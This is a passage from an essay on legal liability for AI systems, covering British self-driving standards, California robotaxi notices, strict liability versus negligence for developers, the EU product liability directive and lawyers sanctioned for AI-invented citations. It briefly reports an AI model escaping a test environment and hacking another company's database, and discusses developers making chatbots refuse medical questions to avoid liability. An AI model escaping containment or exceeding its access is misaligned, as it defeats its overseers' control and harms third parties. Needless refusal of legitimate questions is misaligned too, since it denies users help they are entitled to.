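The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or a record matching that of the safest drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision risks differ between types of road, and some police forces' records have been unreliable. The minister must also decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a meaningful collision record.

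Instead the draft has ten principles, most of which describe behaviour that an examiner could look for. Vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road use
2. stay under control
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
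7. take care around vulnerable road users
8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate.

Under the last principle, a developer that compares its vehicle with human drivers must use figures that represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The organisation responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the test's standard must ensure compliance.

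Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework for testing human drivers to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard for lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Behaviours are easier to test than collision rates, but the words describing them still need interpreting. The department's summary of the evidence it received in 2025, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), includes the complaint that case law has never set an absolute standard for careless driving, and so sets none for careful driving either. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that being "considerate around" cyclists and children sounds weaker than the standard it is meant to express. The technology trade body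 techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports the standard and the choice of behaviours over numbers, but asks for further guidance on applying them.

A more serious problem is that a short test may reveal less about an automated vehicle than about a human driver. A person who handles ten junctions well will probably handle the eleventh. Respondents in 2025 warned that automated vehicles might vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. A test that left out such a situation would not detect the fault, and every vehicle with that software would share it.

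None of this is in force yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). In October techUK said the department was about to analyse the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement, and the department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

The standard will also not decide who gets compensation. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for injuries that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself, even if nobody is proved negligent. The law firm doubts that this covers the self-driving taxis that began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, because their safety drivers must watch the road. Where the 2018 Act does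 apply, a victim can be compensated even if the vehicle drove as well as any careful human could have. Britain therefore uses the human standard to decide which vehicles may drive, while Abbott would use it to limit what their suppliers pay. The department also suggests using it to judge whether a vehicle drove well enough before a collision and whether to impose sanctions.

### California's notices of noncompliance

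California has applied the rules of the road to driverless cars already in service. In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno stopped a robotaxi run by Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket, because the law traditionally charges moving violations to the person driving. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) reports that the police told Waymo about the error instead. Parking tickets had never posed this problem because they go to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo received at least 589 of them in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totaling $65,065, according to Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*.

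Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers. The officer may also hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address.

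The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV. If the officer thought the driving put others at risk of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

A notice under the new law has quite different effects from an ordinary ticket, though some news coverage, such as *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026), described the law as letting police ticket manufacturers. A human driver gets a ticket in her own name, pays a fine or contests it in court, and may get points on her licence. A notice goes to a company, which reports it to the agency that controls its permit. The DMV memo mentions no fine for the violation itself, only a penalty for late reporting.

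Phil Koopman, a researcher on autonomous vehicle safety, told Speedway Media that this may matter little, because a fine of a few hundred dollars means almost nothing to a large technology company. He thinks a documented record of violations is more useful because it lets the regulator act on patterns. Garcia (2026) expects in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery* that the notices will affect the evidence companies must keep and hand over in lawsuits, which may also benefit injured people.

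In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's whole fleet from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Whether or not police notices played any part, this penalty has no close human equivalent. When a person drives badly near roadworks, the state does not ban everyone who learned at the same driving school, but Waymo's cars share the software that made the mistake.

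A California law signed in September 2026 will also let local authorities penalise companies whose cars block emergency operations. Most of the law takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

Gregory Keating, a law professor, told Popular Science that driverless cars "should be treated like any other licensed driver". California has done so only in part. Police officers apply the same traffic rules to driverless cars and human drivers, but the response to a violation by a driverless car resembles the regulation of an airline more than the punishment of a motorist.

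### How far driving resembles medicine and law

Driving is probably the easiest skilled activity to judge this way. The rules are public, most adults have passed a test on them, and bystanders can see whether a car stopped at a red light. Careful drivers also seldom disagree about whether it should have stopped.

Some professional errors are obvious. A legal brief that cites a case that does not exist is faulty whether a lawyer or a program wrote it. But competent lawyers can disagree about whether a client should settle, and competent doctors can disagree about whether to operate. Experienced radiologists often contradict one another and their own earlier readings, even though there is usually a right answer about what a scan shows. In such cases, there can be several answers to the question of what a competent professional would have done.

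Under the Bolam test, English law protects a doctor who follows any responsible body of medical opinion. The test could be very generous to software developers, who would need only to find some respectable radiologists who would have read the scan the same way as the system. Patients at different hospitals benefit from different schools of thought when doctors follow their own judgement, but a widely used system would apply one school's view to all of them, including in cases where that school is wrong.

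The Bolam test also depends on reasons, because under *Bolitho* the opinion that a doctor relies on must have a logical basis. Professional standards therefore depend less on outward conduct alone than driving standards do. An observer can judge a car that runs a red light without asking why, but the radiologists in the Southend case escaped liability partly because of the reasons behind their mistaken reports.

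Software whose only output is "clear" cannot be defended in the same way. A court could ask only whether a competent radiologist might have written "clear", but it would then be testing the software less thoroughly than it would test a radiologist. Developers could narrow the gap by building systems that mark doubtful areas and recommend another scan. Experts could then compare how the system handles a doubtful shadow with how a careful radiologist does when unsure.

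## The view that the developer answers

Abbott and Lior compare the software with a competent person and then make a company pay. Other lawyers would skip the comparison and look at the company itself. To them, the missed tumour is a product failure, and the law already has rules for people who build and sell products.

People who hold that the developer should answer for an AI system's errors disagree about which rules to use. Some want strict liability, while others want a negligence rule, under which liability would depend on how carefully the developer trained, tested and released the system.

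### The same test for a doctor and a developer

American courts often test for negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average.

Suppose people use a medical AI system 10 million times a year, and each use carries a one-in-a-million chance of an injury that costs $500,000. The developer should expect ten injuries, or $5 million of harm. Its engineers find a $2 million fix that would halve the risk. That would prevent $2.5 million of harm, so the developer is negligent if it refuses to pay for the fix.

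A doctor who handles 1,000 cases with the same risk in each faces an expected loss of only $500. Halving that saves $250, and no court would call her careless for not spending $2 million to do it. The developer therefore has to do far more under the same rule. Doctors could in principle pool the cost, since 10,000 of them would handle the same 10 million cases and could pay $200 each. But somebody would have to organise them, whereas the developer can make the decision in one meeting.

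This doesn't yet separate the two camps, because a strictly liable developer would pay for the fix too:

| Rule | Developer's cost without the fix | Developer's cost with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5 million in compensation | $2 million for the fix |
| Strict liability | $5 million in compensation | $2 million for the fix and $2.5 million in compensation |

The five people who are still injured get nothing under negligence, but the developer pays them under strict liability. That extra $2.5 million may also determine whether the developer sells the system at all. If it expects to earn $4 million before these costs, it makes money under negligence and loses money under strict liability. Much of the dispute is about whether it is good that strict liability could keep such a system off the market.

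### Three arguments for strict liability

In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, law professor Frank Pasquale proposes that a system's maker should be strictly liable if the system replaces a physician, but that the patient should have to prove negligence if it only assists one.

His example is the software that doctors use to order prescriptions. One version warns the doctor that two drugs may interact badly and leaves the decision to her. If the warning is wrong, the patient can sue both her and the vendor, but he has to show that the vendor did not take enough care, perhaps by failing to update its data. Another version blocks the prescription, and the doctor cannot override it. If the patient needed both drugs and was harmed by going without them, the vendor and developer should pay, however careful they were. This rule would make the developer of the scan reader strictly liable, because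 the hospital sent the man home without any radiologist looking at his scan.

Pasquale thinks strict liability would push vendors to keep improving systems that might otherwise run on outdated or unrepresentative data, and would deter companies from automating work that still needs a skilled person, who might have caught the error. He wants to keep a workforce of experienced doctors, partly as a backup for when the machines fail. That is a reasonable aim, but it has little to do with what this patient should receive.

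A vendor could also get around the line by selling the same software as "decision support" and requiring a doctor's signature on every report, and so face negligence instead of strict liability. If the doctor has ten seconds for each scan, her signature protects the vendor more than the patient. The prescription example suggests a better test, which is whether the doctor had a real chance to override the system. A court would then have to look at how the hospital used the software rather than how the vendor labeled it.

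A second proposal addresses the problem of many hands, in which a patient cannot tell whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer caused the error. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) would hold all three strictly liable as a single enterprise. The patient could then win without showing which of them caused the error.

The proposal is also meant to give all three strong incentives to take care, but whether it does depends on how they divide the losses. If they split losses equally in the example above, the fix would save the enterprise $2.5 million but the developer only about $830,000. The developer would not spend $2 million on it unless the hospitals and doctors contributed.

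The third argument, from Gabriel Weil, another law professor, concerns the most advanced AI systems. Ramakrishnan quotes him at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in order to disagree. Weil thinks that a negligence claim depends on showing that the developer failed to take a precaution. Some failures of these systems come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court would find no such precaution and the victim would lose. Strict liability would make the developer count those failures as a cost when deciding whether to go ahead.

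Economists usually explain the point with the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. He drives carefully, so he isn't negligent, but the extra miles still put more pedestrians at risk. If he had to pay for every accident regardless of fault, he would take the scenic route only when it was worth that risk.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union has already written strict liability for software into law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985, counts software as a product and anyone who develops a product as a manufacturer. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this covers software that runs in the cloud as well as installed copies. The directive excludes free and open-source software that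 nobody develops or supplies commercially. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative.

The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including:

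- the instructions and labelling
- how people will foreseeably use the product
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale
- whether a product designed to prevent damage failed to do so.

A better version released later does not by itself make the old one defective.

A missed tumour is therefore not automatically a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect a scan-reading system to catch everything. The court has to decide which misses are unacceptable, and will probably hear evidence about what competent radiologists detect. This makes the European rule milder than one that requires the developer to pay for every miss.

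The directive also helps the patient obtain the developer's evidence. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present this evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the developer would otherwise hand over a large volume of test logs.

The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules against this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is the kind that such a defect typically causes. If the technology is so complex that a case remains too hard to prove even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes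 it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Developers also have defences, but they usually cannot argue that a defect arose after sale if it came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still under their control. The maker of Matthias's learning lift would therefore struggle to make that argument. A developer does escape liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can keep existing laws that remove this defence, and can remove it for particular kinds of product. Where the defence remains, it may excuse the failures that Weil most wants developers to pay for.

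The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If an AI legal assistant misses a deadline and the client loses a large claim, the client cannot sue under the directive, although he could sue a human solicitor for the same mistake. The directive is therefore more useful for claims about AI used in radiology or driving than for claims about AI used in legal work.

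A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system without the manufacturer's approval and then puts it into service, but not if it only uses the software. If several companies are liable, the patient can recover the whole sum from any of them, and the developer still owes the full amount even if a radiologist also overlooked the tumour. These rules give patients much of what the common enterprise proposal offers, but national law still governs the liability of doctors and of hospitals that only use the software.

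The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Some guides give 10 December because a correction in May 2026 changed the date. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, so the old rules could govern a claim over a tumour that older software misses in 2027. But Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

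Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, according to Mondaq, only Hungary had adopted its law, and ten other countries had published drafts. The drafts differed notably, although the directive largely forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft, though the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

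The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, which leaves other claims, such as negligence, mostly to national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Britain is considering a change like the EU's, and in October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on bringing software and AI under strict product liability.

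### The case for judging the release

Ramakrishnan defends a negligence standard for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A court would decide whether the developer acted reasonably in training, testing, safeguarding and releasing the model, given the model's risks and benefits. He rejects making the developer vicariously liable for the model's own "negligence", partly because courts would lack a clear baseline for judging it.

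Strict liability seems a poor fit for general-purpose systems. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. A general strict liability rule would make the developer pay for the theft, which he thinks virtually no court would accept. He also contrasts a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information with one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. It may be fair to make the first chatbot's developer pay without proof of fault. But if developers had to pay for every mistake of the second kind, they would have a strong reason to make their chatbots refuse medical questions, and many patients would lose a useful second opinion.

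These arguments are weaker for the chest scan reader. It does one task, its developer can foresee the main way it will fail, and a hospital pays for most of the benefit. Ramakrishnan accepts that the developer of a narrow system can more easily anticipate misuse, but he thinks the worry about losing benefits also applies to narrow systems.

A negligence claim is harder for the patient to prove. Ramakrishnan would make it easier with a malfunction doctrine, which builds on the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the court can infer that somebody was careless without knowing exactly what happened. Similarly, if a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the jury should be free to find the developer negligent without further evidence of what went wrong at the company. In a stronger version,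 the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests three possible definitions:

- behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it
- behaviour that violates society's clear expectations of safety
- behaviour that goes against the developer's own specific intentions.

A missed tumour isn't a crime, so the first definition doesn't help the patient. The third might cover every miss, since no developer intends any. Under the second, which is more useful, missing a mass the size of a fist would count, but missing a faint shadow probably would not, because good radiologists miss those too. The comparison with a competent human is therefore still relevant, as evidence of whether the developer was careless.

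For obvious failures, this doctrine would often lead to the same result as the EU's presumption of a defect. A European developer could reply that its product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and an American one that it took reasonable care, but neither reply will sound convincing in the case of the fist-sized mass.

American negligence law has another gap, because it usually covers physical injury but only sometimes covers purely financial or emotional harm. Suppose a developer is careless and its AI sales agent defrauds a customer. The customer may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the developer had no duty to protect him from financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the law forbids people to do.

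He prefers this to product liability, which American courts might not apply to AI models and which generally requires a sale or distribution. But developers also use powerful models internally. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Negligence law can cover that sort of harm without a sale.

### Whether developers deserve a professional standard

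If negligence is the rule, courts still have to choose a standard of care. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) considers whether courts should judge the people who build AI systems by the customs of their field, as American courts traditionally judged doctors.

He would reserve that treatment for occupations that meet three conditions. The work must depend on personal judgement because the field is not an exact science, those judgements must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and the occupation must serve a vital social function. Medicine meets all three, and Choi has argued that ordinary software development does too.

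The case of AI development is less clear. Developers choose a learning method, its settings and the training data, mostly before training starts, and they often reuse other people's choices. Choi expects AI experts to agree more than ordinary programmers do, which weakens the case for deferring to each expert's judgement. He regards some harm as unavoidable. In 2024 he did not think AI was essential yet, so he thought society could tolerate a rule that led to less AI being produced.

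Choi therefore recommends strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would have courts move to the professional standard where experts disagree, and to ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on a minimum. This position is between the two camps, but it has the awkward consequence that developers could more easily avoid paying for harm as people come to depend more on their systems.

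A standard based on custom also seems risky when a handful of companies build the most powerful systems. If they all skipped the same safety test, skipping it would meet the standard.

Published technical standards probably won't protect developers completely either. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported American cases. Judges almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely treated a breach alone as enough to make a defendant liable. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards mainly as evidence, partly because standards bodies are writing them unusually early, before anyone has much experience of AI accidents. A developer could show the jury its certificate of compliance, but the jury could still find that it should have done more.

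### How the camps answer each other

| Point in dispute | For strict liability | For negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The developer holds the evidence, so the patient should not have to prove carelessness | Ramakrishnan: a clear malfunction can serve as evidence of carelessness |
| Failures that no known precaution prevents | Weil: a court has no missing precaution to point to | Ramakrishnan: releasing the system may itself have been careless |
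| Benefits that the developer is not paid for | Weil: governments can subsidise them | Ramakrishnan: no realistic subsidy would be precise enough |
| Disasters that would bankrupt the developer | The law could require insurance | Ramakrishnan: a developer takes more care if care can clear it |
| Looking for dangers | A developer that pays anyway gains by finding faults it can fix | Ramakrishnan: knowledge of a danger can still raise the damages |

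Ramakrishnan has good legal authority on unpreventable failures. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had defended a lawsuit by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour, and found none. Each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. But these lawsuits are recent, and Character.AI and Google have agreed to settle several of the early ones. Judges sometimes dismiss claims that a company should not have sold a product at all, and they may hesitate to condemn the release of a model that millions of people find useful.

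In the earlier example, the developer expects to earn $4 million from its medical system, and strict liability would cost it $4.5 million. If users also gain $10 million in benefits that they don't pay for, people are worse off overall when the developer withdraws the system. If users gain nothing beyond what they pay for, the system does more harm than good, and it is better that nobody sells it.

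Weil's subsidy would rescue the system in the case where users gain $10 million. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the developer teaches a chatbot to do. Even with government money, the developer would save on compensation by making the chatbot refuse questions about safe doses of a medicine. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and a legislature is unlikely to write one like that. This reply is strong for chatbots but less convincing for the scan reader, since a health service could pay the developer more for each scan.

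Bankruptcy is a problem for both camps. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount costs it nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose system might do $200 billion of damage. Without safety measures, the chance of this is 2%, and the developer has three ways to reduce it. The first three columns of the table below give his figures, and the last two follow from them.

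| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive measures are clearly best for the public. But a strictly liable developer that cares only about money would add each option's cost to its own expected loss, get totals of $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, and choose the basic measures.

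Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better options, because enough care could clear it of all liability. On these figures, that holds only if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable. The developer would then pay $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. But by the cost-benefit test, the court should insist on the comprehensive measures, since the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then have to spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, so it would do better to stay negligent. Compulsory insurance could help in smaller disasters, because an insurer would charge a careful developer less, but in this one the insurer would need $200 billion.

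Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. If the developer tests its scan reader, finds that it misses small tumours and sells it anyway, the patient's lawyer can show that the company knew. In America the jury may then add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. A developer that never ran the test has less evidence to hand over. A court might call the failure to test careless, but the patient would usually have to show what the test would have found.

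A strictly liable developer has more reason to investigate, since ignorance does not excuse it from paying compensation. Ramakrishnan considers this at most a partial solution, because evidence of guilty knowledge would still increase the damages. Disclosure does not solve the problem either, because under the European Union's directive a court can order a developer to produce only evidence it already has, and a developer that ran no tests has no results to produce.

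Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that governments or neutral outside experts should make sure developers investigate the risks before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, medical devices and self-driving cars face more regulation of this kind than general-purpose models do.

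## The view that the professional or organisation using the system answers

Most courts and professional bodies treat an AI system as a tool and look first to whoever relied on it, rather than the developer, to answer for the result. In the chest scan case, that would be the hospital, or a radiologist if one had signed the report.

For English law, the fullest account of this view is the legal statement that Lavy and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026. Courts don't have to follow it but may well do so. The taskforce claims that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. Whittaker (2026), one of the experts the drafters consulted, stresses in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement describes existing law and does not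 propose reforms. The drafters also consulted Abbott, but the taskforce concentrates on what people decided to do with a system, whereas he would focus on whether the system itself behaved reasonably.

### The tool and its user

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features the taskforce has in mind: outputs that are hard to predict from the inputs, opaque reasoning, and users' limited control over the outputs. The taskforce thinks these features don't call for special rules. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or be vicariously liable for it. The question is then whether the people around the system took care. The taskforce wrote that "AI, in a professional's hands, is a tool", and that whether and how to use it is the same question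 as for any other tool.

People can fail to take care at several stages. A hospital might buy scan-reading software from an unproven company without looking into it, or never test whether it suits the hospital's own patients. It might give the software to staff who don't know its limits. Clyde & Co warns that a clinician who does not understand a tool will struggle to show that she used it with reasonable skill. Somebody also has to check the output, and the taskforce thinks a professional who exercises no oversight will probably lose a negligence claim. Solicitors must also be able to explain to a client, at least in broad terms, how the AI works, and must not type the client's confidential information into an insecure system.

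The taskforce describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". That is probably right, but it is not much help to a hospital deciding how much checking is enough, or whether it can send patients home because the software's output was "clear". A court would ask expert witnesses what competent hospitals do and would look at any guidance from regulators. Until hospitals have settled practices, the experts may well disagree, and under the Bolam test disagreement among respectable experts tends to favour the defendant.

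Clyde & Co says clinicians who consult a chatbot should write down why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. A court could then examine the clinician's reasons for accepting the answer, even though it still couldn't learn why the software produced it.

### Failing to use the tool

A professional can also be negligent for not using an AI tool. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) sets out the taskforce's three examples. A radiologist does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost. An auditor checks a very large number of similar transactions without using AI to look for fraud. A solicitor with a large volume of documents to review never suggests to the client that an AI tool might help.

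Under the milder of the two rules that Abbott considered, a court judges only the decision not to use the software. A radiologist who works without it has a defence if a responsible body of radiologists does the same and can give logical reasons, though those reasons will get harder to give as the software improves. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that adoption, resources and support vary a lot across a profession, so it is unclear how the standard will develop. For example, a small rural hospital may not be able to afford software that a teaching hospital uses routinely.

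The patient must also prove that using the software would have changed the outcome. Clyde & Co expects this to be difficult where nobody can recreate the output the system would have given. Proof should be easier with software that reads scans than with a chatbot, because an expert can run the old scan through the same version of the software, if the developer has kept that version. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time.

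A radiologist therefore has to use the software when competent colleagues do, but she also has to judge its output for herself. She looks careless if she accepts a wrong output and stubborn if she overrules a correct one, which mock jurors have tended to punish.

### The hospital's own duty

The taskforce's consultation draft, published early in 2026, covered only vicarious liability. The final statement adds non-delegable duties, which an organisation still owes when it hands the work to someone else. An employer has such a duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work, and a hospital owes one to its patients.

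A National Health Service trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for training the scan reader carelessly. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The trust can then claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. This is close to what Lior wanted, but without pretending that the software is an employee. The patient sues the trust, the one organisation he has dealt with, and the trust, which has the contract and the lawyers, claims against the developer.

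The outcome is less clear if everybody was careful. English courts have generally understood a non-delegable duty as a duty to see that care is taken, whoever does the work, and not as a guarantee of the result. If the developer tested its system well and the hospital chose and used it well, the hospital can argue that nobody breached the duty.

Strict liability would help the patient there, but the British version, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably won't. It covers defective goods, and the taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to treat pure software, or AI supplied as an online service, as "goods". Clyde & Co suggests that radiology equipment with AI embedded in it might qualify. The patient's claim could then depend on whether the hospital bought the scan reader as part of a scanner or installed it separately on a computer. That distinction seems hard to justify, and the Law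 Commission's review of the 1987 Act may remove it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered a claim against a company that denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it replied that people who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page on the same website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the discount within a week of the first booking. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

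Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The airline also could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

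The reasoning seems right, but the case is a weak precedent. Rivers decided a small claim on written evidence. Air Canada did not tell him how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used machine learning. He found the airline careless because the chatbot gave a misleading answer, without hearing how the company had built or tested it. An airline that produced good test records might have done better. No English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. The taskforce expects that a company will generally be liable if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf.

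### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Unlike Moffatt, a lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a brief is not entitled to trust it. Chatbots sometimes produce convincing references to court cases that never happened, and a lawyer who files them has told the court something false.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such "hallucinations". Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported that it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill's count, the lawyers' cases are rising fast:

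| Year | American cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October | 361 |

Some of these decisions contain only a warning. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases, and where a lawyer had to pay a penalty or costs, the median was $3,000. These figures are weak evidence of how often AI misleads lawyers. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed accurate briefs.

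Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that a company called LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in court filings. In 53% the case did not exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% it attributed to a judge words that do not appear in the opinion. A lawyer who checked only that each case exists would miss nearly half of these errors.

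National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a more extreme case than most, the New York trademark dispute *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Failla ordered him to explain, and his explanation looked AI-written and contained another false citation. While the judge was still considering her response, the lawyer filed a reply brief with yet another nonexistent case. At a hearing in August he admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. He had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but had never checked the citations himself.

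Because the judge was acting on her own initiative, she could sanction the lawyer only for bad faith, which is a good deal worse than carelessness. She found that he had acted in bad faith because he either knew the citations were unsound or consciously avoided finding out. She did not object to lawyers using AI, but even on his own account, he had broken the rules by submitting cases he had not read. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the false citations.

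Neither decision depended on why the AI tool invented the cases. The judge did not need to know how the tool worked because the lawyer had a duty to read what he cited. But the client lost its case through a failure it had little chance of noticing, and would have to sue its own lawyer to get anything back.

Another New York lawyer had let other people file papers under his login. One brief contained a leftover line from an AI tool offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), the magistrate judge took the AI drafting as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned duties he could not delegate.

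Courts also consider how lawyers behave after someone notices the error. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said they might have received lighter penalties if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing. This is ordinary professional accountability, and it only works on a person who can choose whether to admit an error.

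### What professional bodies ask for

The American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that managers must set clear policies on how their firm uses generative AI, and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Some courts want firmer rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's supreme court amended its rules in May 2026 to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. A federal appeals court in the South considered requiring a similar certificate but decided against it.

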